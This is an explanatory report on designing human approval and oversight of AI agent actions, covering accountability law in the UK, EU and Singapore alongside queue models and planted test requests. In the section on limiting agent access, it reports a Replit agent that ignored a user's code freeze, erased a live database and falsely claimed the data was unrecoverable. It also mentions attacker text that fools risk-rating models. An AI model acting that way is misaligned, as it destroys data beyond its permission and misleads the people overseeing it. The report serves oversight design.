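Even an approver who catches few mistakes gives an organisation someone to hold responsible. A named person can explain to a customer, an investigator or a court why an action went ahead, and can lose a bonus or a job for carelessness. An AI agent can also give an explanation, but it may not reflect what led to the action, and nobody can fine the agent.

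This is an argument for having one approver per decision, but not necessarily one for the whole organisation. Five engineers who each sign for their own team's changes are as easy to identify as a single duty engineer, as long as the log records who signed. Responsibility is harder to trace when five people could all have objected to the same change and none did.

Holding approvers responsible can also make them worse at the job. At the invented firm, an engineer who catches 80% of harmful changes still lets one through about once every two and a half shifts. If the firm punishes every miss but never a false refusal, it will keep punishing a careful engineer, whose safest course will be to refuse anything unfamiliar. It would be fairer to judge the engineer on whether they took reasonable care, given the time and information available.

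### Named managers in UK finance

UK financial regulators apply a similar test to senior managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a financial firm answers for a defined part of the business. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach or stop it continuing, so a breach alone does not justify action against the manager.

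The regime covers AI without creating a special role for it. David Geale, an executive director at one of these regulators, the FCA, told members of Parliament that senior managers should show that they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when a firm uses AI agents.

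None of this requires a manager to approve an agent's actions. If the invented firm were a bank, its head of technology would more likely have to explain why one engineer had only two minutes for each request, or why nobody had measured the catch rate. A manager's signature would be a poor defence if the manager knew no more than the nine people at Knight Capital who signed statements about its risk controls.

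Some in the industry object that it is too burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to have some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Managers can find out what an agent can delete, and who can stop it, without knowing how the model works. But it is still unclear how much checking the regulator would consider reasonable, which managers also need to know.

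According to the law firm Linklaters, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA in January 2026 to publish practical guidance on individual accountability for AI by the end of the year. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), one lawyer argues that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects.

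The regime also requires regulators to approve people before they take up senior management roles. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes to reduce the number of roles that need this approval and to let firms notify the regulators of some appointments instead. A bill to allow the change entered the House of Lords in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Regulators could still hold a manager to account without having approved the appointment.

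### When the approver takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, a network of ethnographers. The University of Miami's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* describes cases from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. In aviation, people kept focusing on the pilot's responsibility even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

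The invented firm's duty engineer could easily end up in this position. If the engineer approves a deletion because the agent's summary hides the harm, the log will show the approval but not who chose the agent, who gave it access to the customer records or who decided that one person could review 24 changes an hour.

Elish studied high-profile accidents and their media coverage, which can show that operators sometimes take the blame for a system's failure but not how often. Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as user error might be an example of this, although the engineer's permissions were too broad. Some operators who get the blame deserve it.

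In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore lead governments to adopt faulty systems by making them look safe enough to use, and that it moves responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

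One of Green's examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and the department's leaders had decided to use the system.

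Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate and fair in the first place.

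Both arguments have good replies. If the approver has too little power, the organisation can give them more time, better evidence and the authority to refuse. It can also hold senior people responsible for the design of the system, as UK regulators do. Removing the approver wouldn't by itself make those people more accountable, and might mean that nobody has to explain a particular action.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions about people, which are unusually hard to check. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, for example. Green's argument is therefore weaker for agent actions that someone can check against a reliable record, as when an engineer looks up whether a backup exists. It is strong where the approver sees only the agent's own account.

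Green wants government agencies to justify in writing their decision to adopt an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the justification. This is still an approval gate, but people would approve the system once rather than each of its decisions.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, and AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that restarts an ordinary company's servers would probably not count as high-risk.

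The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
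- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An approval gate is one way to provide human control, but people can also interrupt a system under veto control or reverse its output in a later review. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The requirement that a system halt in a safe state matters for actions that are risky to interrupt, such as moving a database.

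Article 14 requires only that the people overseeing an AI system be enabled to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers Elish's concern, because a deployer would break the rule by giving the job to someone with no power to refuse. The Act doesn't specify how many requests that person may handle, and deployers are free to organise their own staff, for example with one central office or an overseer in every team.

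Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. This duty applies whether or not anyone approved the system's actions.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who starts from a colleague's answer may add little, as the hospital studies of double-checking suggest.

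The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A European police force could therefore be exempt in a case like the one in Detroit, where a false match can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

Under Article 26, police need permission to use an AI system to search recorded material for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. The permission must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, and police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from objective, verifiable facts. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and delete the related personal data. The permission covers the use of the system in an investigation, not each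 match. Police also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
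| --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For AI agents, coverage may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

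### Decisions that software makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan could have such an effect, but restarting a server would not.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In those cases the law allows human review to happen after the decision, and only when someone asks for it.

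Adding a person to the process doesn't always take a decision outside the rule on solely automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's closure of the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It found that Uber had not shown its human checks on those decisions were much more than symbolic.

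Regulators want human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds that policies that require this generally expect a reviewer to have the power to override the algorithm, understand how it works and what it produces, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office also warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often.

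Frequent agreement with the AI, like any high approval rate, is weak evidence of careless review. Treating it as a failure could encourage reviewers to refuse sound decisions just to look independent. Green cites several studies in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore has published guidance specifically for AI agents, but it is not law. The country's digital development ministry announced it in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The government agency IMDA wrote the guidance, and the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), includes feedback from more than 60 companies.

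IMDA holds that people and organisations remain accountable for what their agents do, but considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval at "significant checkpoints", such as:

- high-stakes actions, like editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, like deleting data permanently or making a payment
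- unusual behaviour, like opening a database outside the agent's task
- limits that users set for themselves, like purchases above a certain amount.

Tencent's programming agent, one of the framework's case studies, can read files without approval. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. The software prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. One approval can therefore cover many future actions that nobody reviews individually.

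IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers. A low rate of refusals or changes may indicate rubber-stamping, and very quick answers may indicate fatigue or automation bias. These measures have the same weakness as the regulators' test of how often people agree. IMDA's advice to keep requests short, without long logs, should be applied with care, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better with a full log.

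If human supervisors are unreachable, IMDA suggests refusing the action by default, which is what an ordinary approval gate does.

This framework divides responsibility among several groups. Leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users are responsible for how they use them. But IMDA wants one central system to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. An organisation can therefore centralise its records of what agents may do while leaving approvals to the teams.

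### Must a person approve every action?

None of these rules requires a human to approve every action an AI system takes, or a single person to approve all of an organisation's AI actions. The EU's biometric rule comes closest. It requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a match, but one approver would not satisfy it.

| Rule | When a person must agree first | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
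| UK senior managers regime | No general requirement | The firm, with named managers answering for their areas |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | No general requirement, but people must be able to override and stop the system | People the deployer assigns |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Before acting on a match, unless an exemption applies | At least two people |
| GDPR | Before a decision with significant effects on someone, unless an exception applies | Someone with real influence over the decision |
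| Singapore's framework (guidance only) | At significant checkpoints | People with the expertise to judge the action |

The invented firm could therefore send every server change to one duty engineer for approval, but these rules would not require it to. If it also used an agent to reject job applicants, it would have to involve a person meaningfully in those decisions or qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions. From December 2027, it would probably also have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties for that agent.

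## How should an approval system be designed?

An organisation can design an approval system in seven steps. Some of the steps rest on measurements of people, and others only on a model or on what careful organisations already do.

| Step | What it mainly rests on |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Sort actions by how bad and how reversible they are | Practice, and the break-even model |
| 2. Limit what the agent can reach | Practice, and incidents |
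| 3. Choose an approver, a deputy, a time limit and a default | Practice, and the queue model |
| 4. Show the exact action from an independent source, and recheck it before it runs | An experiment for the display, practice for the recheck |
| 5. Cap the load and plant harmful requests | Measurements at airports |
| 6. Let many people stop the system | Practice in safety-critical organisations |
| 7. Measure the results | Airport measurements for the catch rate, practice for the rest |

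### Sorting actions by how easily people can undo them

The first step is to put each action into one of four groups. The invented firm might sort them like this:

| Group | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Run freely | Reading a log |
| Run, then check a sample | Restarting a server, or editing settings when the server keeps the old version |
| Ask first | Deleting files that have no backup |
| Never allow | Deleting the backups |

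Most guidance recommends something similar, but small differences in wording can greatly change the workload. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and requires approval for the rest. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read freely but suggests, as a baseline, that one reviewer approve even low-risk changes. Under that baseline, all 24 of the firm's hourly changes would still go to the duty engineer, although the same page warns against sending everything to a person.

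Reversible actions should skip review only if they are also inexpensive to undo. Suppose that 20 of the 24 changes made each hour are reversible, and that these include 90 of the 100 harmful changes in every 10,000. If the engineer stops reviewing reversible changes, 72 more harmful changes will run per 10,000, or between one and two a shift. The firm will also avoid refusing about 410 sound changes and save the cost of about 8,300 reviews. If a review costs 2% of the gain from a sound change, skipping these reviews is worthwhile only if a harmful reversible change costs less than about eight times that gain. A bad restart, which costs five times the gain, meets this condition, but a mistake that takes a team two days to repair may not.

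Someone also has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. If the firm keeps old versions for a week and checks its sample once a month, many of the changes it considered reversible will be permanent by the time anyone looks. Other actions, such as sending customer data to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

Checking a sample won't find most of the mistakes. If the engineer checks one in ten of the 160 reversible changes in a shift and catches 80% of the harmful ones, they will find about one harmful change every seven shifts. The sample is mainly useful for testing whether changes have been correctly classed as reversible. If 300 sampled changes, about 19 shifts' worth, all prove easy to undo, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the changes in that class belong elsewhere.

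Approval rules based only on the type of action are too coarse. In Yan's experiment, three of the four categories that people wrote rules for contained both actions the task needed and actions that went too far. An "allow" rule for one of these categories would let through unwanted actions, and a "never" rule would block useful ones. The same command can also be harmless on a test server and disastrous on a live one, so the rules should depend on the target and on whether a backup exists.

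AWS recommends using fixed rules to judge which actions are risky. It advises against relying on a language model alone, because an attacker could write text that makes the model rate an action as low-risk. Both rules and models have trouble with unfamiliar actions. When Turan had a model score the risk of 125 mostly difficult actions, catching every dangerous one meant sending nearly every safe one to a person too. The firm should therefore put anything its rules don't recognise in the "ask first" group, and add rules as it learns which actions are safe.

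### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can't delete customer records if its account has no access to them. This protection works however tired the approver is.

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on programming with agents, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the order was only text, and the agent's credentials worked on both the development and live systems. The agent then falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Separate credentials would have prevented the loss even if the agent had still ignored the order, though one incident can't show how often such limits help.

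Limits can also turn an irreversible action into a reversible one. Suppose two of the four changes that need approval each hour are deletions. If the firm's agents can only move files to a holding folder, which the server empties after 30 days, those two no longer need an engineer's approval, and the engineer's queue halves.

Standing permissions widen what an agent may do without asking. AWS accepts them for routine work if each covers one specific command or resource and can be revoked. It advises against granting permission for all future actions of a given type, but many Claude Code users have granted something close to that.

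### Two-minute or ten-minute reviews

With 20 reversible changes an hour running and only sampled, four reach the duty engineer. The queue formula then gives these averages:

| Length of each review | Reviewing per hour | Average time to a decision | Slowest 5% take more than | Average if six requests arrive per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
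| 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | The queue keeps growing |

Two-minute reviews almost eliminate waiting, while ten-minute reviews give the reviewer time to inspect the server and ask the local team what the files are for. Six-minute reviews give each request three times as much review time as the original arrangement and keep the same ten-minute average.

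The best choice depends on how many more harmful changes the engineer catches in a longer review, which nobody has measured for server changes. Suppose a ten-minute review raises the catch rate from 80% to 90%. The engineer then stops nine of the ten irreversible harmful changes in every 10,000 proposals, instead of eight. Based on the earlier costs for reviewing and delay, the longer reviews cost as much as the gain from about 180 sound changes. Stopping one more deletion of the customer records would easily justify that cost, but stopping one more failed update might not.

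Extra review time may not help if the engineer spends it looking at the same screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which forcing people to search difficult images for longer did not reduce the number of targets they missed. The programmers who found hidden faults in agents' code spent nearly twice as long as those who missed them, but they may have been more careful people. The firm should therefore decide what the engineer will do with the time. A ten-minute review might require the engineer to restore one file from the backup.

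For irreversible changes that can wait, the ten-minute review is probably better. Urgent changes should go to the front of the queue, so that a security fix doesn't wait half an hour behind a clean-up. If one request in four is urgent and every review lasts ten minutes, urgent requests then take about 18 minutes on average and the others about 34. This works only while teams use the urgent label honestly, because if they mark every request urgent, the average is 30 minutes again.

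### When the sorting is wrong

The firm can make two kinds of sorting error. The first is to send reversible changes to the engineer, which creates no immediate danger but lengthens the queue. If each review takes ten minutes, one extra request an hour doubles the average time from request to decision to an hour, and two extra requests exceed what the engineer can handle. If each review took two minutes, the engineer could handle all 24 changes with an average time of ten minutes.

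If an irreversible change ends up in the sampled group, it runs before anyone sees it. When the engineer reviewed everything, she missed two of the ten irreversible harmful changes. With perfect sorting and a 90% catch rate, she would miss one. But if one of the ten is wrongly put in the sampled group, it runs, and she misses about 0.9 of the other nine, for a total of about 1.9, almost as many as before. If more than about 11% of irreversible changes are missorted, the firm would have been safer with quick reviews of everything.

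That comparison assumes the quick reviews were good. If the engineer had been catching only 13.6% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did, sorting would help even if it misplaced most of the irreversible ones. A firm therefore needs to know its current catch rate before it can work out how accurate the sorting must be.

Sorting each action separately also misses harm that builds up over several steps, as in the earlier example of the invoice rows sent to an auditor.

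An approval system can also fail after sorting, when people approve actions they should have rejected. In Yan's experiment, agents working under rules that people had written themselves carried out 148 actions that went too far. Only 15 of these ran automatically. People had been asked about the other 133 and approved them.

### Deputies, time limits and silence

The approver should be someone who can judge the request and is awake when it arrives. For a deletion, that may be an engineer on the team that owns the server. If the four requests an hour are divided evenly among five teams and each review takes ten minutes, the average time to a decision is about 11.5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes when one duty engineer reviews them all. The duty engineer can still handle changes that affect several teams.

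If the firm prefers one office, it can name a deputy who takes a request whenever the first engineer is busy. The average then falls to about 11 minutes, with no change in the total amount of reviewing. A deputy who only covers holidays does not shorten the ordinary queue.

The firm also has to decide how long a request may wait. With one engineer doing ten-minute reviews, about 37% of requests would still be unanswered after 30 minutes, so a 30-minute limit would mostly penalise teams for delays in the firm's own queue. If the deputy shared the work, about 7% would still be unanswered.

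If nobody answers an approval request in time, AWS suggests passing it to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. According to UT Austin's lecture, an operator's absence never counts as permission. Blocking is the right default for deleting customer records, but not for fixing a server whose disk is filling up.

When nobody answers a request, the best default is often a smaller, reversible action. For example, the agent could move the oldest logs to another disk until someone replies, which keeps the server running and the files intact. The firm has to choose these defaults in advance for each type of request, much as nuclear regulators decided beforehand what operators may do in an emergency. This advice is based on practice and the queue model, since none of the approval experiments tested what happens when nobody replies.

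### What the approver should see

The display has better experimental support than most other parts of the design. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the volunteers with the fullest display approved the fewest harmful requests and understood the requests best. They correctly answered 82% of questions about the requests, compared with 57% for those who saw a short description. But they found the work more demanding, with an average workload score of 43 out of 100 compared with 27. An engineer with four requests an hour can make that effort, but one with 24 may not be able to.

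The facts on the display came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's description of its work. The recorder logged each command the agent issued and tracked which files were used to make which others. If it did not have enough information to assess an action, it reported the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

A system can also use the same record to block actions before a person sees them. In a test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's instructions. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknown cases, the share of attacks that caused a forbidden effect fell from 43% to 5% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

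AWS also wants reviewers to see the data sources and likely consequences, but it adds the agent's reasoning. The reasoning may help a reviewer understand an odd request, but it can also make a bad action sound sensible. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human approval means little unless the reviewer can independently see what is happening. The firm could show the engineer the facts first, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal the agent's reasoning, though Hossain and colleagues did not test this order.

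Before approving a deletion, the engineer should see the full path of the folder, how many files it contains, when anyone last opened them, and where the backup is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action. "Restore from last night's backup" is more useful than a label such as "medium risk". The system should also show when it can't find a backup.

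The situation can also change between the request and the action. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion of an empty-looking folder at 3:00, and at 3:10 another team saves customer records there. UT Austin's lecture recommends tying each approval to one exact action with a digest, a short code that a program calculates from the action's details and that changes if those details change. Each approval works only once and, in the lecture's example, expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software checks that the files and recipients are still the ones the approver saw. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

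This recheck is based on engineering practice. It matters more when queues are long, because a request that has waited half an hour is more likely to be out of date. The display should therefore refresh when the engineer opens the request.

### How much an approver can review

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, identifies a failure worth planning for, in which oversight work builds up faster than people can intervene. Turan's model gives one reason to limit reviewers' workload, but its account of how people tire is an assumption. Measurements are available for airport baggage screeners, who look for rare threats among many harmless bags.

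European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* tested whether that limit is necessary. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, some with breaks every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless items, though those without breaks reported more distress.

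In a four-month field study at an airport, a group of screeners could work for up to an hour per session. Their detection rate fell over a session only when they viewed many images a minute. They also sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster, which suggests they had become more inclined to say "no threat". The screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the study is weaker evidence about people who can't choose when to stop.

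These results suggest capping the pace of requests as well as the length of a shift. The firm can't take its cap directly from them, because screeners judge several images a minute and the engineer judges only a few requests an hour. The queue is a better starting point. If each review takes ten minutes, the firm might cap requests at five an hour and call in the deputy beyond that. If the deputy is busy too, the agents should stop proposing non-urgent changes, because otherwise both engineers will start skimming.

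### Planting harmful requests

Airports also measure screeners' attention directly. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. At many European airports, screeners who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

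Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The system added a threat image to the scans of 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores also found more of the real items. The odds of finding one were roughly 1.5 times as high for each increase in score of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the screeners' scores varied.

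Many planted images are needed to judge one screener. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

At the invented firm, one planted request a shift would be about 3% of the 32 that reach the engineer, close to the airport's rate. A single engineer would need 100 shifts, or 20 working weeks, to see 100 planted requests. If the firm runs three shifts a day and pools the results, it can reach 100 in about five weeks. That is enough to estimate the catch rate of the whole arrangement to within about eight percentage points, but not to rank the engineers. Planting three a shift would be faster, but at ten minutes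 per review it would take up half an hour of each shift.

Planted test cases also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to a bag.

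If planted test cases are too easy, the catch rate will look too high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a larger share of planted threats than of real items in the covert tests. As their average score approached 90%, it also became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. The firm could base its test cases on past incidents and near misses, and retire those that everyone catches. It should also occasionally run a full test, in which a colleague gets an agent to propose a harmful change that isn't registered in the approval system as a test. This should be done on a copy of the server, where the change can do no damage.

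Planted test cases measure reviewers' attention better than they improve it. Chen and Howe had people search noisy images for a rare target, in a simplified version of breast screening. Either two people checked each image, or one person did and extra images that always contained a target were mixed in, raising the share with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more of the real targets when extra ones were added, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with targets from those without hardly changed. With the same shift, reviewers at the firm would refuse more sound changes, which is worth accepting for irreversible actions but not for restarts.

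The kind of command planted also matters. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which often seeing a water bottle didn't help people find a rare gun, but people looking for any tool found a rare one more often if another tool appeared frequently. Planting only commands to erase everything may therefore do little to help a firm's engineers notice a subtly wrong folder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a less hopeful account of the same research. It reports that the only remedy that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. In one version, each burst had 40 images. Forty ten-minute reviews would take nearly a whole shift, so the method doesn't transfer easily to server changes.

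The firm must make sure that approving a plant can't cause harm. It can do this by changing only what the approver sees, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It should also tell engineers that plants exist and give feedback straight after each decision. An engineer who has just spotted a plant may relax about the real request underneath. The airport system makes the screener inspect the bag again without the false threat, and an approval system should likewise make the engineer review the real request without the plant.

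### Stopping the system and recording why

As on an aircraft carrier, many people should be able to halt an agent even if only one can approve its actions. At the invented firm, every engineer could have a button that suspends an agent's access to the servers. The button must work through the server or the account system, because an agent might be able to ignore an instruction or change its own settings. If an action is dangerous to interrupt, the button should let the agent continue to the next safe point and stop it there.

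The duty engineer then decides whether work resumes, and the firm records who stopped the agent, why, and what would have happened otherwise. A mistaken stop shouldn't count against whoever made it. This step is based on the practice of organisations that chose it for dangerous work, but nobody has compared AI teams with and without it.

Records of refusals and overrides also help improve the rules. If engineers refuse the same kind of change every week, the agent's permissions are probably too broad. Approvals are a weaker guide, because the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Before moving an action to the "run freely" group, the firm should check the results of planted tests and what happened after the action ran in the past.

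Evidence of what an agent did shouldn't come from the agent itself. UT Austin's lecture recommends keeping a receipt for each action, which records who approved it, what the software rechecked and what changed on the system. Someone who relied on the Replit agent's report would have given up on data that could be restored.

### What to measure

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the decision and the times of the request and answer, and watching how many requests are waiting. It also suggests looking for patterns that indicate fatigue. These records can show that an engineer answers in four seconds, but not how many harmful requests the engineer approves. The firm needs at least four measures:

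| Measure | How the firm can obtain it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | Planted harmful requests | The plants are too easy or too familiar |
| False refusals | A second engineer rechecks every refusal | The second engineer defers to the first |
| Waiting time | Times of request and decision, including the slowest 5% | Teams withdraw requests or stop asking |
| Work outside the process | Compare the server's own log with the approval log | Work on personal accounts leaves no trace |

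Rechecking refusals would take little time, because if the engineer refuses 5% of sound requests, there will be between one and two false refusals a shift. The firm could also plant unusual but sound requests, since an engineer who expects a trap may start refusing everything unfamiliar. Airport systems that only add a threat to a bag's image can't measure false alarms properly, but systems that insert a complete image of a bag can include harmless bags.

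The firm needs to read these measures together, because the catch rate can rise even when the firm is stopping a smaller share of harmful changes. Suppose that after the firm introduces ten-minute reviews, the catch rate on requests rises from 80% to 90%, but requests fall from four an hour to two. If the server's log still shows four irreversible changes an hour, half of them are now bypassing the engineer. If harmful changes are as common among those as among the requests, the firm is stopping only 45% of all harmful changes.

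For work that doesn't go through the server, the firm may have to ask staff. An anonymous survey is a reasonable start, since some doctors in the North Carolina hospitals admitted to avoiding the pharmacists. If staff say they avoid the approval process because it takes half an hour, adding a deputy will probably help more than penalising them.
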